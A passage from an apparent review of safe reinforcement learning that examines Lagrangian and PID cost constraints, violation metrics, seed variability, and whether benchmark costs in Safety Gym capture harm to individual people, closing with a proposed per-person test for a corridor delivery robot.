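Average cost can be similar across seeds even when cost varies widely between single episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested five versions of their agent on the easier goal task with the Car robot, using a cost budget of 25 and 5,000 episodes per version. The risk-neutral versions limit the average cost, while the risk-sensitive ones penalise only cost above the budget.

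| Version | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, trained on many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Risk-neutral, trained on one budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Risk-neutral, no budget in its input | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Risk-sensitive, trained on many budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Risk-sensitive, trained on one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

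The average cost of 24.4 in the first row has a 95% interval of ±0.6 over five seeds, so another set of seeds would probably give nearly the same average. However, more than a third of the episodes went over the limit, with an average cost of 46, while the rest averaged about 12. A benchmark table would still class this agent as safe based on its average cost.

Lowering the limit on average cost would be a clumsy way to reduce the number of episodes that exceed 25. The third version's average cost is almost 6 below the limit, but its cost still exceeds 25 in 29% of episodes. UCP exceeds 25 in 9.4% of episodes and earns about a tenth less reward than the third version. The last version almost never exceeds 25, but its reward is lower by roughly another tenth and it has to be retrained for each budget. Its average cost of 2.9 also suggests that it leaves most of the permitted cost unused.

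An agent that exceeded each of three separate limits in 9.4% of episodes would stay within all three in 74% of episodes if the failures were independent, and in as few as 72% if they were not.

### Why costs oscillate during training

The oscillation in the corridor example is also common in experiments. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw oscillations or a slowly corrected overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. They explain this with control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a target. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, which control engineers call *integral control*, and this method tends to overshoot.

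A simplified model shows why. Let $e$ be the cost minus its limit, and let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier at which the cost would stay constant. Suppose the cost falls faster the further $\lambda$ is above $\lambda^*$:

$$\dot e=-k(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta e,$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. Combining the two gives

$$\ddot e=-k\eta\,e,$$

the equation of a pendulum without friction. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. By then the penalty is too heavy, and the cost falls well below the limit before the multiplier comes down again. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag of a quarter of a cycle in their training curves. Real training has some friction of its own, so the swings may die out.

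A larger step size $\eta$ makes the swings shorter and smaller in this model and in Safety Gym, but it lowered the reward in the experiments by Stooke and colleagues. With a very large step size, the multiplier jumped between extremes, and the agent alternated between learning only about reward and only about cost.

Oscillation could be worse with two limits. If one cost peaks whenever the other is lowest, each limit may hold for half of training without both ever holding at once. Stooke and colleagues use a single merged cost, so their experiments do not show how often this happens.

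### PID control

PID control adds a *proportional* term for the current violation and a *derivative* term for a rising cost. With $\Delta$ for the cost minus its limit and $I$ for the running total of $\Delta$ (never below zero), the multiplier is

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\,J_c-J_c^{\text{previous}})\big).$$

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary rule, apart from small differences when a value reaches zero. In the simplified model, the proportional term adds $-kK_P\dot e$ to the right-hand side of the pendulum equation, where it acts as friction.

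The table applies these rules to the costs near Ana from the first four rounds of the corridor example, with every coefficient at 0.02 and no rise in cost before round 1. (A real robot would behave differently under different multipliers, so this compares only the rules.)

| Round | Cost near Ana | Integral only | Plus proportional | Plus derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
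| 2 | 35 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The integral rule applies its heaviest penalty in round 2, when most of the violation is already gone. With the proportional term, the penalty is heaviest in round 1, when the robot is furthest over the limit. In round 4, the cost is still below 25 but rising, so the derivative term raises the penalty before a violation happens.

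Stooke and colleagues tested four Safety Gym environments and averaged the results for each setting over four runs. They measured violation as the total excess cost over all training updates. The proportional term reduced this total for a wide range of integral step sizes, and on the Doggo robot's harder goal task it allowed combinations of high reward and low violation that the ordinary rule never reached. The derivative term removed the overshoot on a button task with a limit of 200. It also slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give people monitoring a real robot more time to step in.

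The multiplier's effect also depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward were ten times larger, the same multiplier would have a tenth of the effect. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. With this correction, multiplying or dividing the rewards by ten left the training curves nearly identical on the Point robot's goal task.

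Later results are less favourable to PID control. Ji and colleagues found that it spent less of training far over the limit than PPO-Lagrangian but ended over the limit on nearly twice as many navigation tasks, so smoother training evidently does not guarantee a safe final policy. PID control also helps less when the limit is zero, because the integral total then never falls. When Wagner and colleagues tested it with a zero limit, its average reward was negative on five of seven tasks, with unsafe episodes counted as zero.

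*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that continually estimates unexpected changes in the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID rules are special cases of the new controller's formula. In simulated tasks, the new controller reduced oscillation and did better than the existing methods.

### Measuring violations during training

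Ray and colleagues summarise safety during training by the average cost per step, or *cost rate*. They count all costs, including those within the limit, because equal costs usually mean equal risk. They acknowledge that the cost rate can hide oscillation, since an agent that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that always stays at 25. If the costs alternate between whole training updates and the limit is 25, the measure used by Stooke and colleagues distinguishes the two agents, because only the first exceeds the limit.

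*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) reports the share of updates that violate the cost limit, counting only updates at which the cost is close to the limit. This tests how precisely an algorithm controls the cost, but it may leave out a policy that is far over the limit.

None of these measures distinguishes one long violation from several short ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. For each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, by the episode's length $l_\tau$. They then take the worst episode in each batch and average over batches:

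$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\Big].$$

In an example from Eckel and colleagues, two paths through a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe stretch is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. In a 50-step episode, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. The researchers argue that a long violation is usually more harmful, and that the agent learns more about where the boundary lies from brief crossings. Agents explore most at the start of training, so the researchers calculate EMCC separately for each third. They can also restrict it to the worst batches.

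The argument applies to hazards whose harm builds up over time, such as heat or radiation, but not to a vase that breaks at the first touch. EMCC also depends on whether costs are merged. If the corridor robot spends four steps too close to Ana and the next four too close to Ben, the merged cost shows eight consecutive unsafe steps, although neither person was at risk for more than four.

Batch size may also distort comparisons between algorithms. Eckel and colleagues list 10 episodes per training round for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on their small benchmark, Circle2D, but one for the three methods based on SAC. If each round is one batch, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are scored on the worst of ten episodes, while the SAC methods are scored on a single episode. For an agent whose episode scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, going from one episode to ten would by itself raise EMCC from 0.10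 to 0.18.

Their experiments also show why using few seeds is a problem when an algorithm can get stuck. In Circle2D, an agent has to find the best safe position near a forbidden zone. On the easiest level, only two of the five algorithms had any runs that reached the right corridor, and on the two hardest levels, none got there safely. Each result averages three seeds, so one lucky run counts for a third of an algorithm's average.

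### Reruns and replication

Fixing the seed does not always make a result repeatable. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reran five training runs on one of its tasks. The reward differed by as much as 47% between a run and its repeat, and in four of the five pairs the cost differed by more than a factor of two at some point in training. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, repeating a run changed the results about as much as changing the seed. The paper therefore advises researchers to reproduce averages over seeds rather than individual training curves. It used three seeds for most tasks but ten for the hardest driving task.

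Results also vary between training runs in reinforcement learning in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. It also cites a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues on a set of Atari games. More than half the time, comparing averages over five runs per task led them to find an improvement that did not exist.

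Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best quarter and the worst quarter of runs before averaging. This makes reward comparisons more stable, but it summarizes safety poorly. If six of eight runs have a cost of 10 and two have a cost of 80, the interquartile mean is 10, because it drops both dangerous runs. The ordinary mean is 27.5, which is over the usual limit.

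*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium by interquartile mean and reports confidence intervals. On the Point robot's goal task, its two methods had costs of 30.3 ± 17.9 and 23.3 ± 11.4. The paper marks the first as a violation of the limit of 25 and treats the second as safe, but the uncertainty is too large to support either conclusion.

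None of the Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium or multi-agent MuJoCo studies discussed here reports how many seeds met every cost limit. Kim and colleagues come close by counting a violation whenever any of their three costs exceeded its limit, but they count violations over all of training, so the total does not show how many final policies were safe.

The closest example, from a different kind of problem, is *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026). It counts an episode as safe only if the robot meets every constraint at every step, and it reports the safety rate of the worst of ten seeds, each tested on 1,000 episodes. The method first trains a backup policy that steers the robot back to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. A second policy then does the task, and the method adjusts any action that would leave the backup policy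 unable to return the robot to that region.

The method was safe in every episode on two tasks: keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a quadrotor through a loop. For a single policy, 1,000 safe episodes put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%. Ten successful seeds alone would only show that fewer than 26% of training runs fail, but a mathematical proof also covers the runs that were not tested. The proof requires an exact model of how the robot moves, which the algorithms tested on Safety-Gymnasium generally don't use.

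## Whether benchmark costs can represent harm to different people

An algorithm that met every limit in every training run would still have protected only vases, marked floor areas and robot joints. Whether it would also protect Ana and Ben depends on how closely costs from people resemble the benchmark costs.

### The case for the benchmarks

A training algorithm receives only numbers. If a researcher renamed the vases in a simulation "Ana" and the pillars "Ben" but left every position, cost and limit unchanged, PPO-Lagrangian would train the same policy. Difficulties that come from the numbers, such as oscillating multipliers and conflicting gradients, would therefore be the same whether the costs represented harm to people or to objects.

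Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a cost function learned for a safety rule will transfer to a new task more readily than a reward function. Their example is the rule "do not physically strike a human", which applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another. The conjecture is about reusing a cost function, though, and an algorithm that has learned to avoid vases may still fail to learn to avoid people. They recommend a more relevant experiment, which would train an agent in one environment, move it to another with the same safety requirements but a different task, and check whether it still keeps within its limits.

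The relabelling argument holds only if the numbers stay the same. Costs from real people would differ from benchmark costs in several ways, most of which make the problem harder. One exception is that people step aside, which could make a robot's job easier. An algorithm that fails on the benchmarks, where the simulator reports every cost exactly, is therefore unlikely to succeed with people. Success on the benchmarks is much weaker evidence of how an algorithm would perform with people.

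### One limit for several individuals

Safety Gym separates costs by type of hazard, not by individual object, so even a designer who keeps the types separate pools the costs from all objects of the same type. Suppose a task has four gremlins, which are moving objects that the robot must not touch, and a limit of 24 steps of contact with them per episode. A robot that hits one gremlin for 24 steps meets the limit, and so does a robot that hits each gremlin for 6 steps.

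Recording a separate cost for each gremlin would not help much. Safety Gym draws a new random layout for every episode, and the robot's distance sensors detect gremlins but do not distinguish between them. If all four follow the same rules of movement, they must have the same average cost over many episodes, whatever the policy. A robot that hits whichever gremlin is nearest for 24 steps in every episode would average 6 steps per gremlin and meet four separate limits of 6. People are not interchangeable in this way. If Ana's desk is next to the parcel shelf, she is the one the robot disturbs every day.

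The other benchmarks also lack costs that represent harm to different people. The agents in multi-agent MuJoCo are parts of one robot, so setting a limit for each agent would not limit the harm to each person. Zheng and colleagues divide a cost among the robots that caused it rather than the people who would suffer it.

### Averages, reactions and consent

A limit on average cost lets low-cost episodes make up for high-cost ones. In an earlier example, a robot had a cost of 5 near Ana in 90 episodes and 200 in the other 10, and its average of 24.5 met the limit. If a hospital robot with the same costs meets a different patient in every episode, ten patients had a cost of 200 each. In that case, averaging over episodes pools costs across people, even if the designer never adds two people's costs together.

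One remedy is to limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst episodes. The worst tenth of the hospital robot's episodes have an average cost of 200, far over a limit of 25. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this measure to train a robot that moves through crowds. But its formal problem has a single cost covering everyone in the crowd, so the worst episodes might all be bad for the same person.

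Vases and gremlins also do not respond to the robot as people do. Ana might step back when the robot approaches, or take a longer route to avoid it. Her recorded cost would fall, even though the robot had made her day worse. Ben might walk in front of the robot because he knows it will stop.

Consent can change whether an event is harmful. Ana wants the robot within half a metre of her when she is waiting to take a parcel, but the same distance may bother her an hour later. A cost function could account for consent if the robot's observations showed whether she had agreed. Safety Gym assigns the same cost to touching a vase whenever it happens.

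The same contact can hurt one person more than another, and what protects one person may endanger another. The benchmarks contain opposed costs, such as the minimum and maximum speeds in the tests of GradS. A designer can settle a conflict between two speed limits by deciding which matters more for the task, but settling a conflict between two people also requires a reason why one of them should bear more of the risk.

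### Unreported harm and the limit of 25

A simulator computes costs from the exact position of every object, but a person might not report that a robot came too close. Suppose Ana reports every close pass and Ben reports half of his, and the robot learns from these reports with a limit of 25 for each of them. If both reported costs settle at the limit, Ana's true cost is 25 and Ben's is 50. Separate limits do not prevent this, because the multipliers are adjusted using only the reported costs.

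Ray and colleagues do not explain why they chose a limit of 25, and the number has no connection to what anyone would tolerate. They argue that a limit marks the point beyond which extra safety has little value, but it is hard to see why that point would be 25 steps out of 1,000 for physical contact with a person.

Ji and colleagues call human-centred safety constraints paramount when people and AI work together, but write that these considerations "have not been fully integrated" into Safety-Gymnasium. They also warn that their simulation results may not transfer well to complex real applications.

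### Robots in simulated crowds

Studies of robots that move among pedestrians are closer to the corridor problem. *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a robot to cross a 12-metre square with 20 simulated people in it. A trajectory predictor estimates where each person will go, and a second method estimates how far off each prediction may be. The robot incurs a cost for entering a buffer around a person's current position or around the next two predicted positions. The buffers around predicted positions grow when the predictions are unreliable.

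At each step, the cost is proportional to the deepest intrusion into anyone's buffer. If the robot is 10 centimetres inside both Ana's buffer and Ben's, the second intrusion adds nothing to the cost. However, the limit is strict, at about 0.16 metres of total intrusion per episode. No one person's total can exceed this combined total, so meeting the limit also keeps each person's average per episode within it.

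The table compares SoNIC with two other ways of training the robot, using three seeds for each. In the middle column, one person in five can walk at up to 2 metres per second, faster than anyone did during training.

| Training method | Collisions, ordinary crowd | Collisions, some people rushing | Seconds to the goal, ordinary crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for intrusions | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.5 |
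| Limit on collisions | 5.7% | 17.3% | 19.9 |
| Limit on intrusions (SoNIC) | 2.9% | 12.8% | 17.5 |

The collision limit was 3%, but the trained robots collided at nearly twice that rate even in the ordinary crowd. Collisions are rare and end the episode, so the robot learns little about which earlier actions led to them. A limit on intrusions gives it more to learn from and roughly halved the collision rate, although the robot took 30% longer to reach its goal than with a fixed penalty. But SoNIC's collision rate more than quadrupled when some people rushed, so a robot that stays within a limit in one crowd may exceed it in another.

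The people in these tests could not see the robot and did not try to avoid it. This was deliberate, because a robot that learns among people who give way may come to rely on them doing so. Yao, Zhang and colleagues also trained robots among people who did react, and these robots did not adapt to unresponsive people. Robots trained with unresponsive people did adapt to responsive ones. Leaving out people's reactions may be a cautious choice for training, but the collision rates probably include people walking into the robot as a result.

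*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) counts a collision as active if the robot kept advancing when it could have yielded, and as passive if, for example, a pedestrian walked into the robot while it was almost stationary. Active collisions carry the heaviest penalty. The penalty for coming close to someone rises with the robot's speed, and is twice as large at full speed as at a standstill. These penalties are all part of the reward, so no pedestrian has a cost limit, and enough progress towards the goal can offset the penalty for disturbing someone.

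*Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to setting separate limits for different people. The robot follows one person through a room with 39 others. It has three costs, for its distance from the person it follows, for intruding on other people and for coming too close to obstacles. Each cost has its own multiplier and critic. The requirements conflict because a detour around a pedestrian can make the robot lose the person it is following.

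The followed person has a different kind of requirement from everyone else. Less intrusion on other people is always better, but the robot should be neither too far from the person it follows nor too close. If $d_t$ is the distance to that person and $d_{\text{personal}}$ the edge of their personal space, the cost is

$$C_t^F=k_1\max(0,\,d_t-d_{\text{personal}}),$$

and its expected total must equal a target $\delta^F$. The multiplier can therefore become negative, which rewards the robot for keeping more distance. But the target applies to an average. With a target equivalent to 1 metre outside the personal space, a robot could spend half the episode 2 metres outside it and the other half inside it, where this cost is zero.

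In Gong and colleagues' tests, their method had a higher success rate and fewer collisions than both optimisation-based planners and reduced versions of the method. They also ran the policy on a real robot. A designer can use their method to protect the followed person differently from the crowd, but the other 39 people still share one cost, which is again the deepest intrusion on any of them. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) also uses a single cost for the whole crowd.

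### Cars and other road users

Research on self-driving cars has gone further in estimating harm to each individual. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define each road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause them. Harm depends partly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's velocity. For road user $A$ in a collision with $B$, the change is

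$$\lVert\mathbf{v}_A-\mathbf{v}_B\rVert\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B},$$

where the first factor is their speed relative to each other and the second is $B$'s share of their combined mass.

If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle and is travelling at 5 metres per second, the cyclist's velocity changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. The harm model also distinguishes people inside vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, who have no protection.

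The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk for each one. It rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path is available. For this check, it adds risks together only for the car itself, which meets several other road users at once, so each of the others has something close to a separate limit. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of the maximum to social consensus and suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication.

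In 2,000 simulated scenarios, this planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at lower risk than a selfish planner did, while the risk to the car was similar under both. The benefit was less clear in the few accidents that occurred. The other road users did not react to the car, so the test could not include one of the planner's principles, which is to give less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. The method also plans each path directly, so the results do not show whether a training algorithm could learn to stay within such limits.

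*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applies the same harm model to safe reinforcement learning. Its agent, EthicAR, trains on traffic recorded by Waymo, using a Lagrange multiplier and extra practice on rare dangerous moments. EthicAR calculates a risk $R_i$ for each road user but merges these risks into one cost with three weighted parts: the average risk, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and the worst possible harm to anyone.

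The second part penalises a policy that puts all the risk on one person, which an ordinary sum would not do. But it can also make spreading harm look harmless. Suppose three people have risks of 0, 0 and 0.3. With equal weights, the first two parts add up to

$$\frac{0+0+0.3}{3}+\frac{0+0.3+0.3}{3}=0.1+0.2=0.3.$$

If all three people have a risk of 0.3, the average is 0.3 and the differences are zero, so the total is again 0.3. Exposing two more people to the same danger therefore doesn't increase these parts of the cost. If each person had a separate limit of 0.2, the policy that endangers one person would break one limit, and the policy that endangers all three would break three.

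Li and Okhrin tested their agents on 75 new traffic scenes. Each cell in the table gives the average risk to others, followed by the risk to the car.

| Cost used in training | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's risk | 0.071; 0.029 | 0.088; 0.031 | 0.099; 0.031 |
| Only the car's own risk | 0.099; 0.041 | 0.157; 0.044 | 0.119; 0.025 |

A similar agent trained without either cost had a risk of 0.398 to others and 0.082 to itself. Using a cost that included everyone's risk reduced the risk to others by 75% to 82%, while using one that included only the car's own risk reduced it by 61% to 75%. (The costs differ, so the same limit is not equally strict for both.) A collision is bad for both parties, so most of the improvement does not require including anyone else's risk in the cost. We can therefore learn little from these scenes about what happens when protecting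 one person endangers another.

The method also predicts the movements of pedestrians and cyclists from their recorded future paths, with noise added. This is valid only if they would follow those paths whatever the car did. The cost treats all road users equally, but the reward subtracts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Li and Okhrin note that extra weights in the cost could give vulnerable people more protection. Any such weight would again set a rate for trading harm to one person against harm to another, which separate limits would avoid.

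*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) points out that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter even before a collision. A car in a driver's blind spot may have a clear view of that driver, who doesn't know the car is there. The paper's planner therefore estimates risk from both road users' perspectives. In 683 scenarios, a version that balanced the two perspectives reduced other road users' risk by 8% to 22% compared with a selfish version, while the car's own risk rose by 7% to 9%. A version that ignored the car's own risk did worst overall because the car took on so much risk.

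The reduction is an average over road users, so it does not show that each one was safer. If two people's risks changed from 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.05 and 0.30, the average would fall by 12.5% while the second person's risk rose by half. The simulated road users did not react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues had to assume how uncertain each one was about its movements.

### Separate requirements for groups

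Research on fairness often gives each group its own constraint. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) sets a minimum average reward for every group. In one small test, an agent moves between points on a graph that belong to different groups. The agent gets the most reward by going to a point belonging to Group 2 and staying there, which yields up to 0.3 per step but leaves other groups with nothing. Since the agent can be at only one point at a time, serving another group takes time away from Group 2.

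The algorithm alternates between a learner, which looks for the best policy, and a regulator, which runs that policy for 500 episodes and responds if any group falls short of the required minimum. As that minimum rose, total reward fell, until every group received the same amount. The groups' interests are directly opposed, which is rare in the safety benchmarks. But the problem is small enough to solve with an exact planning method, and the groups miss out on a benefit rather than suffer physical harm.

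*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead limits the difference between groups' rewards and treats this as a CMDP with several constraints. Limiting the difference does not guarantee any group a good result. If one group can get at most 50, another gets 80, and the permitted difference is 10, the only way to meet the limit is to lower the second group's reward to 60 or less. Each group also has its own policy and environment, so unlike Ana and Ben, the groups never compete for the same space.

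*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) requires fairness at every time step, so a group cannot be treated badly early on and compensated later. However, the requirement applies to a randomly chosen member of each group. A limit for a group therefore protects an individual only if the group has one member. For example, if a group has two members with costs of 0 and 50, the average cost is 25, but one member suffers all the harm.

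The studies with the most relevant tests each remove some of the objections to the benchmarks:

| Study | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yao, Zhang and colleagues | People whose movements are hard to predict | A separate cost for each person |
| Gong and colleagues | A separate requirement for one person, in conflict with the safety of others | Separate costs for the other 39 people |
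| Geisslinger and colleagues | A risk check for each road user, and unequal vulnerability | Training, reactions and a justified limit |
| Li and Okhrin | Unequal vulnerability in safe reinforcement learning | Separate limits, and reactions from pedestrians and cyclists |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues | Different knowledge and risk on each side | Individual limits and reactions |
| *Intersectional Fairness* | A separate minimum for each group, with opposed interests | Physical harm and protection for individuals |

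None of them trains an agent with a separate cost limit for each person.

### A test with one cost per person

Such a test would not need much new technology. The corridor robot could deliver parcels in episodes of 1,000 steps among four simulated people, each modelled on a volunteer. They would keep the same identities, habits and usual places in every episode, and the robot would be able to tell them apart. The numbers below are placeholders:

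| Person | Situation | Minimum distance | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sits beside the parcel shelf | 0.5 m | 20 steps |
| Ben | Sits opposite Ana | 0.5 m | 10 steps |
| Carla | Walks on crutches and cannot step aside quickly | 1 m | 5 steps |
| Dev | Often collects parcels from the robot | 0.5 m | 20 steps |

The volunteers would set the real distances and limits after watching a robot pass them at various speeds. Each simulated person would have a cost of 1 for every step in which the robot was too close without their consent. Dev could suspend his own cost, but nobody else's, while he collected a parcel. A person would also have a cost of 1 for every step in which they had to wait or change course because of the robot. This second cost would stop the robot from gaining by driving people away, and researchers could measure it by running the same episode without the robot.

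Ana and Ben would sit 1.1 metres apart on opposite sides of the main route. This leaves a strip 10 centimetres wide in which the robot's centre is at least half a metre from both, so steering too far from one of them would disturb the other. Before comparing algorithms, researchers would need to show that a hand-written controller can deliver parcels within all four limits. They would also train agents with one person's limit removed at a time, to check that each limit is strict enough to affect the agents' behaviour.

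A training run would pass only if it met all four limits at once in at least 950 of 1,000 test episodes. If all 30 seeds for an algorithm passed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 9.5%. Researchers would publish each person's cost in every episode, along with the number of parcels delivered.

Three variations would address the remaining objections:

- **A merged limit.** The same learner would train with one limit of 55, the sum of the four. If the robot spent all 55 steps too close to Carla, it would meet this limit while exceeding hers elevenfold.
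- **Exchanged limits.** Ana and Ben would swap limits before a new round of training. If the robot still disturbed Ana more, the layout would be deciding who bears the cost, not the limits.
- **Missing reports.** The robot would learn of only half the steps that count against Ben, while the score would use all of them.

The same algorithms could then run on Safety-Gymnasium's standard tasks. If the algorithms that did best there also protected all four people most reliably, that would be direct evidence for using the standard benchmarks as a substitute. If the rankings differed, the variations could help show why. For example, an algorithm might handle a merged cost well but exceed the strictest of the four people's limits.
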